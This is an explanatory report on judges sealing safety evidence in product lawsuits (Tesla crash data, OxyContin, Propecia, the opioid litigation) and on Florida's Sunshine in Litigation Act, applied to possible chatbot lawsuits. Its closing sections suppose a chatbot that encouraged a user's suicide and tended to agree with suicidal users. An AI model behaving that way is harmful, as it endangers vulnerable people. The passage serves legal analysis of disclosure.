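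According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the *Post* argued that Tesla drivers can already see individual pieces of their own data on a phone or the car's screen. The judge answered that the same information could still be confidential once Tesla had gathered it for the government. An AI company could make the same argument about a large collection of transcripts, even though each user has read their own.

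The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests, because the company had come to rely on it. A regulator that grants confidentiality freely at first may therefore find it hard to become stricter. Whoever sets up a reporting system for AI incidents would do better to say at the start which parts of the reports will be public.

Withholding the software version reduces the reports' usefulness the most, because without it nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether an update fixed or introduced a fault. NHTSA can, but it depends on Tesla to report promptly. By September 2025, the agency had opened an audit because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

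### What a car doesn't record

Vehicle data rarely contain anything as private as a teenager's last messages. The Benavides snapshot showed a road, a parked vehicle and two people beside it. In the *Post*'s lawsuit, the main privacy question was whether to reveal where each crash had happened. The judge thought the privacy interest in withholding the locations was "barely greater than de minimis", or barely more than negligible, but wanted more information before deciding.

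The case for secrecy is therefore mainly about privacy with AI transcripts, whereas with carmakers it was mainly about engineering secrets, which were sometimes worth protecting. Carmakers' documents contained very little private speech, while one user's transcript contains hardly any trade secrets but may include the most private things that person ever wrote. Someone could think that every GM roof test should have been public and still want a judge to review a transcript carefully before releasing it.

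A roof test was also useful to every owner of the model tested, because their vehicles had much the same roof. A chatbot may answer two people quite differently, so one transcript is weaker evidence of what it will say to the next user. The closest equivalents to GM's tests are an AI company's own safety evaluations and internal reviews. These cover a product that millions of people use, and the company can usually share them without revealing anyone's messages. The car cases therefore support disclosing those documents much more strongly than they support publishing the chats.

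## What did secrecy hide in lawsuits over drugs, and how common was it?

In drug lawsuits, secrecy hid evidence that the painkiller OxyContin often wore off hours before its maker said it would. It also hid a company's assessment of reports of depression in men taking a baldness treatment. Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence about health or safety in about half of the largest federal product cases. It is harder to show that this secrecy caused deaths, because doctors and regulators already knew some of what was in the files.

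### OxyContin

In 2001 West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin as a painkiller that people needed to take only twice a day. The state alleged that Purdue had misled doctors about the drug's risks, partly by claiming that each dose gave 12 hours of steady relief and that this made OxyContin less addictive than other opioids. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), Purdue gave the state's lawyers thousands of pages of memos, marketing plans and notes from sales calls under a protective order.

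When Purdue tried to end the case before trial, the state responded by filing some of these documents as evidence. Judge Booker Stephens ruled in 2004 that a jury could find for the state on that evidence, but he left it under seal. West Virginia law required him to weigh secrecy against the public's interest and to explain his decision, and he did neither. He told Reuters that he kept the evidence secret because both sides "agreed and asked me to seal it". Purdue settled for $10 million almost immediately after the ruling, and the evidence stayed in a courthouse vault.

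In lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2007, at least 16 other judges let the parties seal Purdue's internal documents without explanation. In one later case, Philip Thomas, a Mississippi lawyer, received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records and wanted to send 21 documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. It seems doubtful that one of them, the script Purdue asked its sales staff to use with doctors, was a secret.

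In May 2016, the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation based on three decades of Purdue documents, many of which courts had sealed. MinnPost (2016) reported that the documents showed Purdue knew before it began selling OxyContin that the drug wore off early in many people. Boston magazine's *How Purdue Pharma Hooked the Nation on OxyContin* says that in one company study in Puerto Rico, about half the patients needed more medicine before the 12 hours were up. When the drug wears off early, it can cause pain and withdrawal that only the next pill relieves, and this cycle can lead to addiction. When doctors complained, Purdue's sales staff advised them to prescribe bigger doses.

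Stephens then began giving the records to news organisations that asked for them, nearly 12 years after he had sealed them.

### A leak and a faulty redaction

The OxyContin evidence became public only because someone leaked it, and leaking sealed evidence is risky. David Egilman, a Brown University professor of family medicine, was an expert witness in a lawsuit alleging that Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa could cause excessive weight gain and diabetes. He gave confidential Lilly records to the *New York Times*. Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions against him, and in 2007 he agreed to pay the company $100,000. About a year later, Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the drug and agreed to pay $1.4 billion, as Levine and Girion told Congress.

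The guilty plea suggests Egilman was right to worry about Lilly's conduct, but it doesn't show that the leak led to the prosecution, since prosecutors have their own powers to obtain documents. The threat seems to have made him more careful. When he later reviewed Purdue's records as an expert witness, he tried to get similar evidence released through a Massachusetts court instead of leaking it. In 2012, after the judge seemed sceptical, Egilman withdrew the request because he feared that a ruling against him would hurt later requests.

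The evidence about Propecia, Merck's treatment for male baldness, came out by accident. More than 1,100 men sued Merck, alleging that the drug caused sexual problems that continued after they stopped taking it. In 2017 one of them, Paul Dawson, filed a brief with passages blacked out, but a Reuters reporter was able to read all of them by pasting the text into Microsoft Word. In the brief, Dawson accused Merck of understating how many men in its trials had sexual symptoms and how long the symptoms lasted.

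Merck settled most of the lawsuits in 2018 for a combined $4.3 million, a few thousand dollars each. Reuters asked the court in September 2019 to unseal the brief and its exhibits, and Merck and Dawson opposed the request. Dawson dropped his opposition once Reuters made clear that it didn't want his medical records. Merck released some of the documents in October 2020, according to the PFS Foundation's *Propecia Litigation Library*, but it kept opposing the release of 11 exhibits.

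Magistrate Judge Peggy Kuo ordered all 11 exhibits unsealed in January 2021. Merck had argued mainly that they stopped being judicial records when the case settled, because no judge would ever rule on the motion they supported. Another federal judge in New York had recently accepted that argument, but Kuo (2021) rejected it in *Order on Motion to Unseal*. She held that the public's right of access begins when a party files a document and survives a settlement, since otherwise the parties could end that right whenever they liked.

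Merck's other arguments were poor and mostly about competition. It wanted to keep secret a one-page invitation to an October 2000 meeting because, Merck said, its choice of participants was "proprietary business information". It also wanted to hide a 1994 marketing report. Kuo found no evidence that releasing either document would harm the company now.

Kuo left two exhibits sealed because they concerned another man's medical history, and someone had apparently filed them in Dawson's case by mistake. She could easily separate public from private evidence because they were in different documents. In a chatbot case, the same messages may show how the product behaved and describe the user's mental health, so a judge would have to separate public from private evidence line by line.

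### Did the secrecy cost lives?

Reuters counts 245,000 opioid overdose deaths between West Virginia's settlement with Purdue and the disclosures of 2016. That number can't measure the harm from sealing, because it includes deaths from heroin and other opioids, and deaths that would have happened however much doctors knew about OxyContin. Levine and Girion state more broadly that hundreds of thousands of people died or suffered serious injuries *after* judges sealed evidence, but they don't claim to know how many of those people the evidence would have saved.

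The documents are strong evidence of what Purdue knew. But the FDA already knew some of this, having approved the 12-hour schedule on evidence that it worked for at least half the patients in a test group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors are on the front lines of opioid addiction* (2016). The sealed files contained complaints from doctors, so they had noticed the problem too. In a journal on pain medicine, Della Volpe quoted one response to the disclosures, which was that doctors should already have understood that the drug would last longer in some patients than in others.

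A doctor whose patient asked for the next pill after eight hours could not see that the request was part of a pattern, and might have attributed it to unusual pain or a growing addiction. The doctor would probably have judged it differently after learning that Purdue had found the same thing in its own studies and that many other doctors had reported it.

The FDA might not have done much with the sealed evidence. Purdue says it gave the agency "all or most" of the 21 documents Thomas wanted to send. If that is true, the sealing kept little from the FDA, though it is then unclear why Purdue fought to stop Thomas from sending them. In 2019, three years after the disclosures, Purdue could still say that OxyContin "has been deemed safe and effective for 12-hour dosing".

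Insurers are more likely to have responded to earlier disclosure. The sealed records showed that Purdue promoted the 12-hour claim because insurers would otherwise be reluctant to pay for a drug that differed little from cheaper painkillers. So Purdue apparently expected to lose sales if insurers stopped believing the claim. Katherine Clark, a congresswoman who has investigated the opioid crisis, also thinks earlier disclosure would have led insurers to cover the drug less and doctors to prescribe it less.

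Some patients would have switched to other opioids, which are also addictive, so a drop in OxyContin prescriptions would not have reduced deaths by as much. But OxyContin sales passed $2 billion in 2008, and the drug was still reaching new patients. If, for illustration, disclosure in 2004 had prevented 1% of the later overdose deaths, it would have saved about 2,450 people. The secrecy probably led to some deaths, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

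The case is weaker for Propecia. In a 2009 assessment among the unsealed papers, Merck called depression an "important potential risk". The company had received 218 reports of depression worldwide over ten years, plus nine of suicidal behaviour, and decided that routine monitoring was enough. An estimated 4.6 million men had taken the drug by then. People don't report every side effect, but these numbers don't show that Propecia caused depression or suicide.

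The FDA also had much of this information. In 2010 one of its safety evaluators recommended a warning about suicidal thoughts after noting nine suicides among men who had taken finasteride, the drug's active ingredient. Two FDA physicians disagreed because they would have expected more suicides among such patients. The agency sided with the physicians, and Reuters later found the documents in the FDA's online repository, according to Fox Business' *Merck anti-baldness drug Propecia has long trail of suicide reports, records show*. European and Canadian regulators reviewed similar reports and required a warning in 2017 and 2019, before Kuo unsealed anything.

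Patients were the ones who lacked this information. A man deciding whether to treat baldness can reasonably refuse a small, unproven risk that he might accept from a cancer drug, and European regulators gave a similar reason for their warning. The claim that secrecy led to deaths is easiest to believe when owners could simply have stopped using the product, as with Remington's rifle.

### How common was sealing?

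For many years, people debated court secrecy with very little data. In 1991 Arthur Miller, then a law professor at Harvard, wrote that critics of secrecy relied on anecdotes, and opponents of reform cited his article for decades. In 2017 Reuters set out to collect the missing data.

Its reporters searched Westlaw's records of 3.2 million civil suits filed in federal court between 2006 and 2016. They used machine learning and some manual checks to look through 90 million docket entries (the lines in a court's log of a case) for signs that someone had filed material under seal. They found sealed material in at least 65% of product-liability cases.

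That figure doesn't show what the judges sealed, and some of it must have been medical records that were rightly sealed. So four reporters spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest product-liability cases of the previous 20 years. All were multidistrict litigations, which group many similar federal lawsuits before one judge for pre-trial work, and together they covered nearly 250,000 lawsuits. The reporters worked out what the sealed documents contained from the passages left visible and from public filings that described them. Judges sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115 cases, and gave no reason in 85% of those 55.

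The reporters could have missed a lot, because they couldn't count a document if the parties hid even its description, and they didn't look at state courts, where West Virginia had sued Purdue. Their method could also have made the evidence sound worse than it was, because the public descriptions often came from lawyers trying to win. The reporters decided for themselves what was "relevant to public health", and that label doesn't mean that the evidence was correct or that regulators lacked it. Girion had also worked on the 2016 OxyContin investigation, so she wasn't a neutral observer of court secrecy. The 85% is the most reliable of these results, since anyone can check a docket for an explanation.

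Miller told Reuters that its analysis helped fill the gap he had described. Judge Richard Story, who spoke for the federal judiciary at a congressional hearing in 2019, didn't dispute the findings. He acknowledged that it "can happen" that judges fail to examine sealed documents as they should.

A later academic study reached a similar conclusion about judges' explanations. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, analysed more than 2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. They estimate that judges granted about 90% of requests to seal. The researchers point out that the rate could be high only because lawyers ask when they have a good reason, so they also read more than 600 of the orders. About half cited no legal standard, and many of the others cited the lower "good cause" standard when they needed the higher one. Only 3% contained a specific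 finding of fact. These cases are old, so practice may have changed.

The share of cases with sealing depends heavily on which cases one counts:

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases that were completely sealed | 0.2% | Federal Judicial Center, cited by Engstrom and colleagues |
| Federal civil cases with at least one sealed document | About 3% | Engstrom and colleagues |
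| The same, among cases that reached summary judgment | About 10% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Federal product-liability cases with any sealed material | At least 65% | Levine and Girion |
| The 115 large product litigations, with sealed health or safety evidence | About half | Levine and Girion |

The gap between 3% and 65% may exist partly because most civil suits end before anyone files much evidence, while product cases usually involve medical records and company files. Multidistrict litigation may also contribute, because one sealing order can cover thousands of grouped lawsuits. If Reuters counted each lawsuit separately, a few judges' decisions could account for much of the 65%.

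Even in cases with secret settlements, the public can usually learn what the plaintiff alleged. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found that parties filed a sealed settlement agreement in less than 0.5% of civil cases, and that the complaint was open to the public in 97% of those. Sealing mostly hides the evidence, which a regulator or doctor would need before acting on the allegation.

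### Why nobody objects

Sealing requests rarely meet opposition. In the cases that Engstrom and colleagues studied, the other side contested about 7% of requests, expressly agreed to 18%, and didn't respond to about 75%.

Defendants have the most obvious reason to want secrecy. Al Cortese, a lobbyist who led the corporate campaign for it, argued that a company's files remain private even in a court case, and that regulators have ample power to demand what they need. Companies also say that unproven allegations mislead the public. This is a fair concern, because a lawyer can make one alarming email look like company policy. But the defence bar's main trade group went much further in 1987, urging lawyers to ask for protective orders even when they could "make no special claim of confidentiality", according to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*.

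Plaintiffs' lawyers accept secrecy because they want the documents quickly. Frances Hughes, West Virginia's chief deputy attorney general during the Purdue case, said the state accepted sealing to get the evidence without a long fight. Claims Journal's *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep its Secrets* (2019) reports that in nearly all of the 55 litigations where Reuters found sealed health or safety evidence, the plaintiffs' own lawyers had filed it under seal. In 45 of them, the protective order let the parties mark almost any document confidential. Lawyers challenged the secrecy in 23 and nearly always lost, so it is reasonable for a lawyer not to try.

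Judges are relieved when the parties agree. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge who ran the Federal Judicial Center, said of lawyers who fight about everything, "when they finally agree on something, you're all too happy to accept that". Courts also measure how efficiently judges get through their cases, and judges face no penalty for failing to explain a sealing order.

Court rules used to make secrecy harder. From 1938, federal rules required litigants to file important discovery material with the court. In 1978 this allowed Ron Motley, a lawyer for sick asbestos workers, to find a public list of evidence from another lawsuit. The list led him to the papers of an asbestos company's president, who had written in 1935, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Motley gave the papers to other lawyers and a reporter, and Congress held hearings within months. In 2000 a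 rule change barred lawyers from filing most discovery until they used it in the case. Clerks had complained for years about storing millions of pages, and companies facing product lawsuits had lobbied for the change.

A plaintiff's lawyer can still negotiate a narrower order. Eric Holland, who represented women suing Johnson & Johnson over talc and cancer, got the company to agree to mark as confidential only trade secrets, personal information and similar material. As a result, internal documents showing that some of its talc had tested positive for asbestos became public, and scientists used them in a presentation to the FDA. But Holland had just won a $4.7 billion verdict against the company, which gave him more leverage than most lawyers have.

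Engstrom and colleagues propose paying the legal fees of outsiders who successfully challenge sealing. By one count they cite, outsiders intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3% of the cases where someone requested it. Their research centre at Stanford is hiring a lawyer whose job will include filing such challenges, according to Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026).

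### The Sixth Circuit's opioid ruling

In 2019, two newspapers showed that outsiders can successfully challenge secrecy in a lawsuit. About 1,300 public bodies, mostly cities and counties, had sued opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies, and Judge Dan Polster was handling their cases together in Cleveland. The plaintiffs wanted the Drug Enforcement Administration's sales database, ARCOS, which records every shipment of prescription opioids from manufacturer to pharmacy. The agency objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and interfere with its investigations.

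Polster ordered the agency to produce the data under a protective order that required the plaintiffs to keep it confidential, black it out of anything they filed, and return or destroy it when the cases ended. Oliva points out in *Opioid Multidistrict Litigation Secrecy* that the order never mentioned good cause, which federal rules require even for unfiled evidence. Motley Rice, one of the plaintiffs' firms, explained in *Sixth Circuit ruling regarding ARCOS data in the opioid litigation is welcome* that the plaintiffs' lawyers accepted these terms because they were the "shortest route" to the data.

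*The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper, the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*, then asked for the data under state public-records laws, since counties now had copies. Polster ruled that the counties could not release it. The newspapers appealed, and in June 2019 the Sixth Circuit threw out both his protective order and his orders allowing sealed filings (Clay, 2019, *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*). Judge Guy dissented in part, but all three judges agreed that Polster had not given adequate reasons for sealing. Courthouse News reported that Clay, in finding no good cause for the protective order, cited Polster's own earlier description of the data as ordinary business records, which he gave when he made the agency hand it over.

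Soon after the ruling, Polster lifted the protection for data up to the end of 2012, although two large distributors, AmerisourceBergen and McKesson, went back to the appeals court to try to stop him. Levine and Girion (2019) reported in *U.S. congressional panel to probe court secrecy* that by September he had allowed much more information from the litigation to become public. But the Sixth Circuit was mostly enforcing rules from its earlier cases. Polster, who was overseeing the most closely watched litigation in the country, had not followed those rules until two newspapers paid for an appeal.

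### Archives after the settlements

Sometimes the settlement itself makes the evidence public. When American cigarette makers settled with 46 states in 1998, they agreed to release internal records, which now run to more than 26 million pages. The records showed that the companies had manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted and paid for research to influence policy. Health officials in 160 countries have used them, according to Reuters. American smoking rates have since fallen to historic lows, though higher prices and smoking bans presumably contributed a lot too.

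State attorneys general copied this approach in opioid cases. They rejected companies' attempts to keep the evidence sealed or get it back, and obtained court orders for a free, permanent public archive, which the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University maintain. One release contained more than a million documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, according to a statement in the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

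These archives have two advantages over unsealing documents one case at a time. Researchers can search several companies' records together without having to guess which exhibits to ask a judge for. The archives also consist mostly of emails, board minutes and business plans, so they can show what executives knew without publishing patients' medical histories.

The weakness of these archives is that they come late. The states could demand one because they had enough evidence and legal power to force whole industries to settle, and by then the harm had gone on for decades. West Virginia had the Purdue documents by 2004, but it was suing alone and had to agree not to publish them in order to get them.

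## Do state laws against secret litigation work?

State laws against secret litigation occasionally help plaintiffs in state court whose lawyers know about them. But lawyers seldom invoke these laws, federal judges don't apply them, and nobody appears to have used one against an AI company.

Most of these anti-secrecy statutes, which limit orders or settlements that hide dangers to the public, date from around 1990. The *Washington Post* published a series on secret court files in 1988, and more than 30 states considered reforms. The Florida Senate's 2011 review lists statutes in Florida, Virginia, Arkansas and Washington, and a rule adopted by the Texas Supreme Court.

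### Five ways to limit secrecy

| Law | What it reaches | What triggers it | Who may object | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, section 69.081 | Court orders, including those covering unfiled discovery, and private settlements | A "public hazard" | Any substantially affected person, including the news media | Whether the material concerns the hazard or could help people avoid injury |
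| Texas, Rule 76a | Filed records, plus some unfiled discovery and settlements | For unfiled material, a probable harmful effect on public health or safety | Anyone | Whether a specific, serious interest in secrecy clearly outweighs openness and safety, and nothing short of sealing would protect it |
| Washington, RCW 4.24.611 | Secrecy terms in settlements and final orders | An injury claim over a product or toxic substance that allegedly endangers others | Outsiders can challenge the terms in court | Whether secrecy is in the public interest |
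| Virginia, section 8.01-420.01 | Protective orders in injury and death cases | A lawyer wants to share evidence with a lawyer in a similar case | Whoever the protective order protects can oppose sharing | Whether to permit it |
| Arkansas, section 16-55-122 | Settlement terms | An environmental hazard | The statute doesn't say | Nothing beyond whether the term hides such a hazard |

The Arkansas statute is no use against a chatbot, because it covers only substances or conditions that may affect land, air or water.

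Of the other state laws, Virginia's is the most modest and possibly the most practical. It lets a lawyer share evidence with another lawyer who agrees in writing to obey the original protective order, so nothing becomes public. It could have helped the Haeger family see Goodyear's tyre tests before they settled. It also suits chat logs fairly well, since a second family's lawyer could read a company's internal reviews while the first family's messages stayed private. However, regulators and other users would not see any of the evidence.

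Washington's statute applies at the end of a case, when the parties want to make the secrecy permanent, and does not restrict protective orders while the case is under way. If an outsider challenges the secrecy terms, the judge can make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. A newspaper could therefore recover the cost of an expensive challenge if it won, but could have to pay the company's lawyers if it lost.

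Texas has the broadest rule, under which some evidence counts as a court record even if nobody has filed it. Leatherbury and Thomas explain in *Texas*, a guide to access to the state's courts, that any person may intervene as of right to argue about sealing, and that anyone who took part in the hearing can appeal immediately. But the Texas Supreme Court weakened the rule for unfiled discovery in *General Tire v. Kepple* (1998). It held that a judge need not consider whether such evidence counts as a court record unless someone in the case raises the issue. Usually nobody raises it when the company and the plaintiff both want secrecy.

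### What Florida's law requires

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes furthest in one respect, because it can release evidence regardless of what the two sides have agreed. The Florida Senate's *Sunshine in litigation; concealment of public hazards prohibited* (2015) gives the text of the law, which legislators last amended in 1996. It defines a public hazard as an "instrumentality" that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". This can be a device, product, procedure or person, or a condition of any of these.

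Florida law bars courts from entering any order that has the purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard, information about it, or information that might help people protect themselves from it. The word "effect" matters because judges who sign routine protective orders rarely mean to hide anything.

A company that wants to keep documents confidential must file a motion and show good cause. The judge then inspects the disputed material in private. If the material concerns a public hazard, or could help people avoid being hurt by one, the judge must allow disclosure, but only of the portion necessary or useful to the public. Trade secrets get protection only if they are unrelated to the hazard.

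The Act also voids any part of a contract that conceals a hazard. If a family accepted a settlement, promised silence, and then talked about the danger, a Florida court should refuse to enforce the promise. The family could presumably keep the money, since only the concealing part is void.

On its plain wording, the Act allows people to disclose information but doesn't require them to. A newspaper can get an order lifted and still have no documents if the family's lawyer chooses not to share them. This gives a bereaved family some control over their child's messages, which they would lose under a law that forced publication.

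### How Florida's courts shaped it

In 1994, Ronnie Jones, who repaired tyres for the public schools in Dade County, was inflating a school bus tyre when it exploded. He suffered severe brain damage and needed two spinal fusions. A jury awarded him $1.8 million and put 80% of the fault on Goodyear, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. Judge Green (2003), in *Jones v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company*, restored it and also cancelled the confidentiality order covering Goodyear's documents. She reasoned, in two sentences, that the tyre was a public hazard because the jury had found that it injured Jones. She didn't discuss whether it was *likely* to injure anyone else, although the jury had blamed the tyre's design, which gave her some reason to think so.

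Goodyear then asked for the private inspection that the Act describes, but Judge Rothenberg and her colleagues refused in 2005. Carlton Fields' *Time For A Legislative Overhaul Of The Sunshine In Litigation Act*, a critique from a law firm that defends manufacturers, explains that Goodyear had obtained the confidentiality order without any inspection, over Jones's objection, and so had given up its right to one. Goodyear also argued that releasing the documents was pointless because the public already knew about the tyre from the verdict. The court answered that the documents might still contain information that could protect people. Beyond the verdict's finding that a product hurt someone, the company's files may show how it did so and which other models have the same fault.

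The ruling made Goodyear so cautious that in its next Florida case it objected to a confidentiality order that would have protected its own documents. The Schalmo and McClintock families had sued over a tyre that came apart on a motorhome. The trial judge, expecting many technical records that he couldn't understand, let each side mark its own documents confidential and offered to settle any disputes later. Villanti (2008), in *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Schalmo*, called this approach "logical" but contrary to the statute, because the judge had to examine the disputed documents first and decide "upfront" whether they concerned a public hazard.

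The tyre was the G159, and heat tests that the Haegers had never received came to light in this case, though they might have come out at trial even without the Act. The federal investigation of the tyre did not begin until nine years after Villanti's ruling. Even when a law permits disclosure, someone still has to send the documents to people who can act on them.

Joan Hall-Edwards, whose son died in 1997 when a 1996 Ford Explorer rolled over, had less success in court. Her lawyers asked a judge to declare the Explorer a public hazard, although Ford had no request for secrecy pending in that court. The judge held a one-hour hearing, refused to hear Ford's witnesses, and declared Explorers from 11 model years a public hazard. Salter (2009) threw out the order in *Ford Motor Co. v. Hall-Edwards*. The Act applies only when a judge has ordered confidentiality or a defendant is asking for it,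 and it governs particular documents. Ford was also entitled to know the evidence against it and answer it at a proper hearing. Salter was plainly annoyed that the plaintiff's lawyers, some of whom had other cases against Ford, had rushed to circulate the order, and he wrote that the statute was not meant to supply "a tactical pejorative".

The last of the main cases limits the kinds of injury that count. David Stivers had been an expert witness for consumers suing over car loans. Ford's finance company paid him $55,000 to settle his own lawsuit, and he promised not to testify against it or discuss it with the media. He kept testifying, and when the company sued to enforce the agreement, he argued that the Act made it void. Gross (2000), in *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit Co*, conceded that the statute is "broadly drafted" and doesn't define injury, but concluded from its history that legislators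 were worried about tangible dangers to health or safety. Losing money on a car lease was not such a danger, so the Act did not void the agreement.

### Four objections

Critics complain most about the definition, because almost every product has hurt someone and will do so again. Carlton Fields quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's remark that more than a dozen people could be expected to die from swallowing toothpicks over the next 13 years, and adds high-heeled shoes and ashtrays as examples. On a literal reading, the maker of any of these products could lose confidentiality for its files.

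Nobody seems to have used the Act against toothpicks. A Florida Bar representative told Senate staff that lawyers are meant to use it when a manufacturer knows of a continuing hidden defect that could hurt people who haven't been warned. That would be a good definition, but the statute doesn't use it. Legislators could fix this by adding the word "hidden" or limiting the Act to dangers that an ordinary user wouldn't expect.

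A second objection is that the judge has to find a danger before the trial meant to establish whether there was one. If the jury later clears the product, the documents are already public and the Act gives the company no remedy. This is a real drawback, although judges make early findings in other settings, such as when they rule on preliminary injunctions. Washington's statute largely avoids the problem because it refers to an "alleged" hazard. The judge there can weigh the public's interest in the information without declaring the product dangerous, so a plaintiff's lawyer has no such declaration to publicize.

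The work for judges is harder to avoid. Florida's courts have sometimes passed it to a special master, a lawyer the court appoints for a particular job, but only if both sides consent. Chat logs might be easier to review than tyre records, because a judge can read a conversation without engineering training, even if it takes a week. The judge would need an expert for the safety flags and model evaluations that go with it.

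Finally, business groups argue that companies will settle less often, or pay less, if they can't buy silence. The Florida Senate notes that the state's courts strongly favour settlements. Plaintiffs could lose too, since silence is one of the few things they can offer in a settlement. But a law can still let the parties keep secret the terms they often care about most. Texas, for instance, excludes the settlement amount from what it treats as a court record.

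Evidence on settlement rates is thin. In 2002 the federal trial court in South Carolina stopped sealing settlement agreements filed with it, and Joseph Anderson, the judge who led the change, later said that cases had continued to settle. His court could be unusual, and parties there can keep an agreement secret by not filing it. Florida's statistics wouldn't resolve the question either, because trials have become rarer across the country for other reasons and a law that lawyers hardly use would barely affect the numbers.

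Lawyers have also attacked the Act on constitutional grounds. Besides the takings objection, they argue that only the state's supreme court may write rules of procedure. Florida's legislature can repeal a court rule by a two-thirds vote of each house, but the Act received 79 votes in the House of Representatives, one short of the 80 it needed. No court has struck the Act down, and the 2005 *Goodyear* ruling held that it had a reasonable purpose. The argument about procedure remains open because Goodyear raised it too late and the *Hall-Edwards* court did not need to decide it.

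### Why so few people use it

Practitioners told the Florida Senate that the Act comes up mostly in product cases, especially against carmakers, and "is not frequently invoked in general". They said people rarely use it against private settlements. Faegre Drinker's *Protecting Confidential Information and Avoiding 'Public Hazard' Labeling* (2020) found only a handful of Florida court decisions on the Act in 30 years, the most recent being *Hall-Edwards* in 2009.

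Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act may have more influence than published decisions show. RumbergerKirk's *Florida Sunshine Litigation Act Public Hazard Definition Could be Hazard for Defense* warns companies that once a plaintiff alleges a public hazard, even in a letter, they must ask for the judge's review before producing documents confidentially, or risk losing protection. Faegre Drinker adds that this review requires something close to a trial, and that plaintiffs who know this may use it as leverage. Some companies probably give up confidentiality for a few documents to avoid the review, and published decisions don't record those concessions. Associated Industries of Florida's *Proposed Bill on Tort Reform* (2005), which went to the legislature, included a repeal of the Act. A business lobby would be unlikely to seek repeal if the law had never burdened its members.

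But invoking the Act can also hurt the plaintiff. A lawyer who alleges a public hazard gives up the quick access to documents that a protective order brings, has to wait while the judge reads the files, and may have to pay experts for a hearing that does not benefit the client. The media can also enforce the Act, but the evidence a newspaper would need to decide whether a case is worth the trouble is confidential.

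### Would a chatbot be a public hazard?

Suppose a 19-year-old in Tampa kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged him to do it. His mother sues in a Florida state court. The company offers to produce the chats, the safety flags and its internal reviews if the judge makes them all confidential. She objects under the Act.

A chatbot is almost certainly an "instrumentality" under the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether software is a "product" in product liability law, but the Act doesn't depend on the answer, because its list of examples isn't exhaustive. In *Stivers*, Gross took "instrumentality" to mean a "means" or "agency", and a chatbot can easily be a means by which someone comes to harm. The company might reply that its chatbot produces words, and that nobody considers a novel a public hazard because it is sad. That could be a serious free-speech defence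 to paying damages, but it is a less convincing reason to hide company records, since the Act wouldn't restrict what the chatbot says.

The mother would do well to define the hazard narrowly. The statute covers a "condition" of a product, so she could point to the tendency of the model her son used to agree with suicidal users in long conversations. If she called every version of the chatbot a hazard, she would repeat the mistake Hall-Edwards's lawyers made when they called 11 years of Explorers a hazard.

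**Has it "caused" injury?** This would be the hardest part to show. Under *Jones*, she could treat the question as settled after a verdict in her favour. But *Schalmo* requires the judge to decide it before entering the confidentiality order, when no jury has heard any evidence. The company would bring psychiatrists to testify that suicide has many causes and that her son was ill before he opened an account. The Act doesn't specify who must prove causation or how strong the proof must be. If she only had to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, the transcript might be enough, together with expert testimony on how encouragement affects someone in that state. If the judge required proof that her son would otherwise have lived, she would probably fail at this stage.

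She could also rely on someone else's injury, because the definition doesn't say that the product must have hurt the plaintiff. Evidence of other deaths might help her, although the *Hall-Edwards* court had earlier reversed a verdict in the same case because jurors heard about other Explorer crashes without proof that those crashes were similar.

Whether a chatbot is "likely to cause" injury depends on whether the judge considers the risk to one user or to all of them. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance a year of dying by suicide because of it. The risk to any one user is tiny, but the chatbot would cause about five deaths a year, and a year with none would be very unusual. Counting across all users makes sense for a law about public hazards, but it would also make toothpicks "likely to cause" injury. The better way to distinguish chatbots from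 toothpicks is by what users already know. Everyone knows that a toothpick is sharp, but only the company may know how often its chatbot goes along with a suicidal user.

If the judge found a hazard, the mother could publish the parts of the record that are useful to the public. These would include the chatbot's replies, the flags the company ignored and its test results, but not her son's account of a friend's abortion. The Act has no separate exception for privacy, so the limit to useful portions would be the only protection for the people he mentioned. It could protect them well if the judge took the time to apply it.

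### If the company has retired the model

Florida's Act applies only to a hazard that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. An AI company that withdrew a model the week after a death could argue that the model can no longer hurt anyone, so the Act doesn't apply and the records can stay secret. Carmakers and tyre makers have never been able to make this argument as easily, because their old products stay on the road for years after a recall, whereas an AI company can switch a model off for every user on the same day.

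The argument is good if the model is really gone, but it fails if other companies can still reach the model through the API or people have downloaded copies. It is also weak if the replacement behaves similarly, which is quite possible when a developer built it from the same data and methods. This is another reason to define the hazard as a tendency rather than a version number.

If the company had updated the model, it would say that it had fixed the problem. The judge should then want to see tests of the new version on conversations like the son's. Tests showing that the fix had failed would themselves be information about a public hazard, and the company would have a good reason to publish tests showing that it worked anyway.

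It is odd for a law to let a company hide the history of a danger by ending it. Such a law has some merit, because it rewards companies for ending dangers quickly. But parents whose children used the old model would still want to know what it might have told their children, and rival companies could be about to make the same mistake.

### Federal court

Most of this matters only in state court. Federal courts apply state law to the substance of a claim but follow their own procedure, and in *Ronque v. Ford Motor Co.* (1992), a federal judge in Florida disregarded the Act after holding that it is a rule of procedure. Faegre Drinker reports that federal courts in Florida have continued to take that view. Under *Hall-Edwards*, the Act also can't override a federal court's confidentiality order when the same evidence turns up in a state case.

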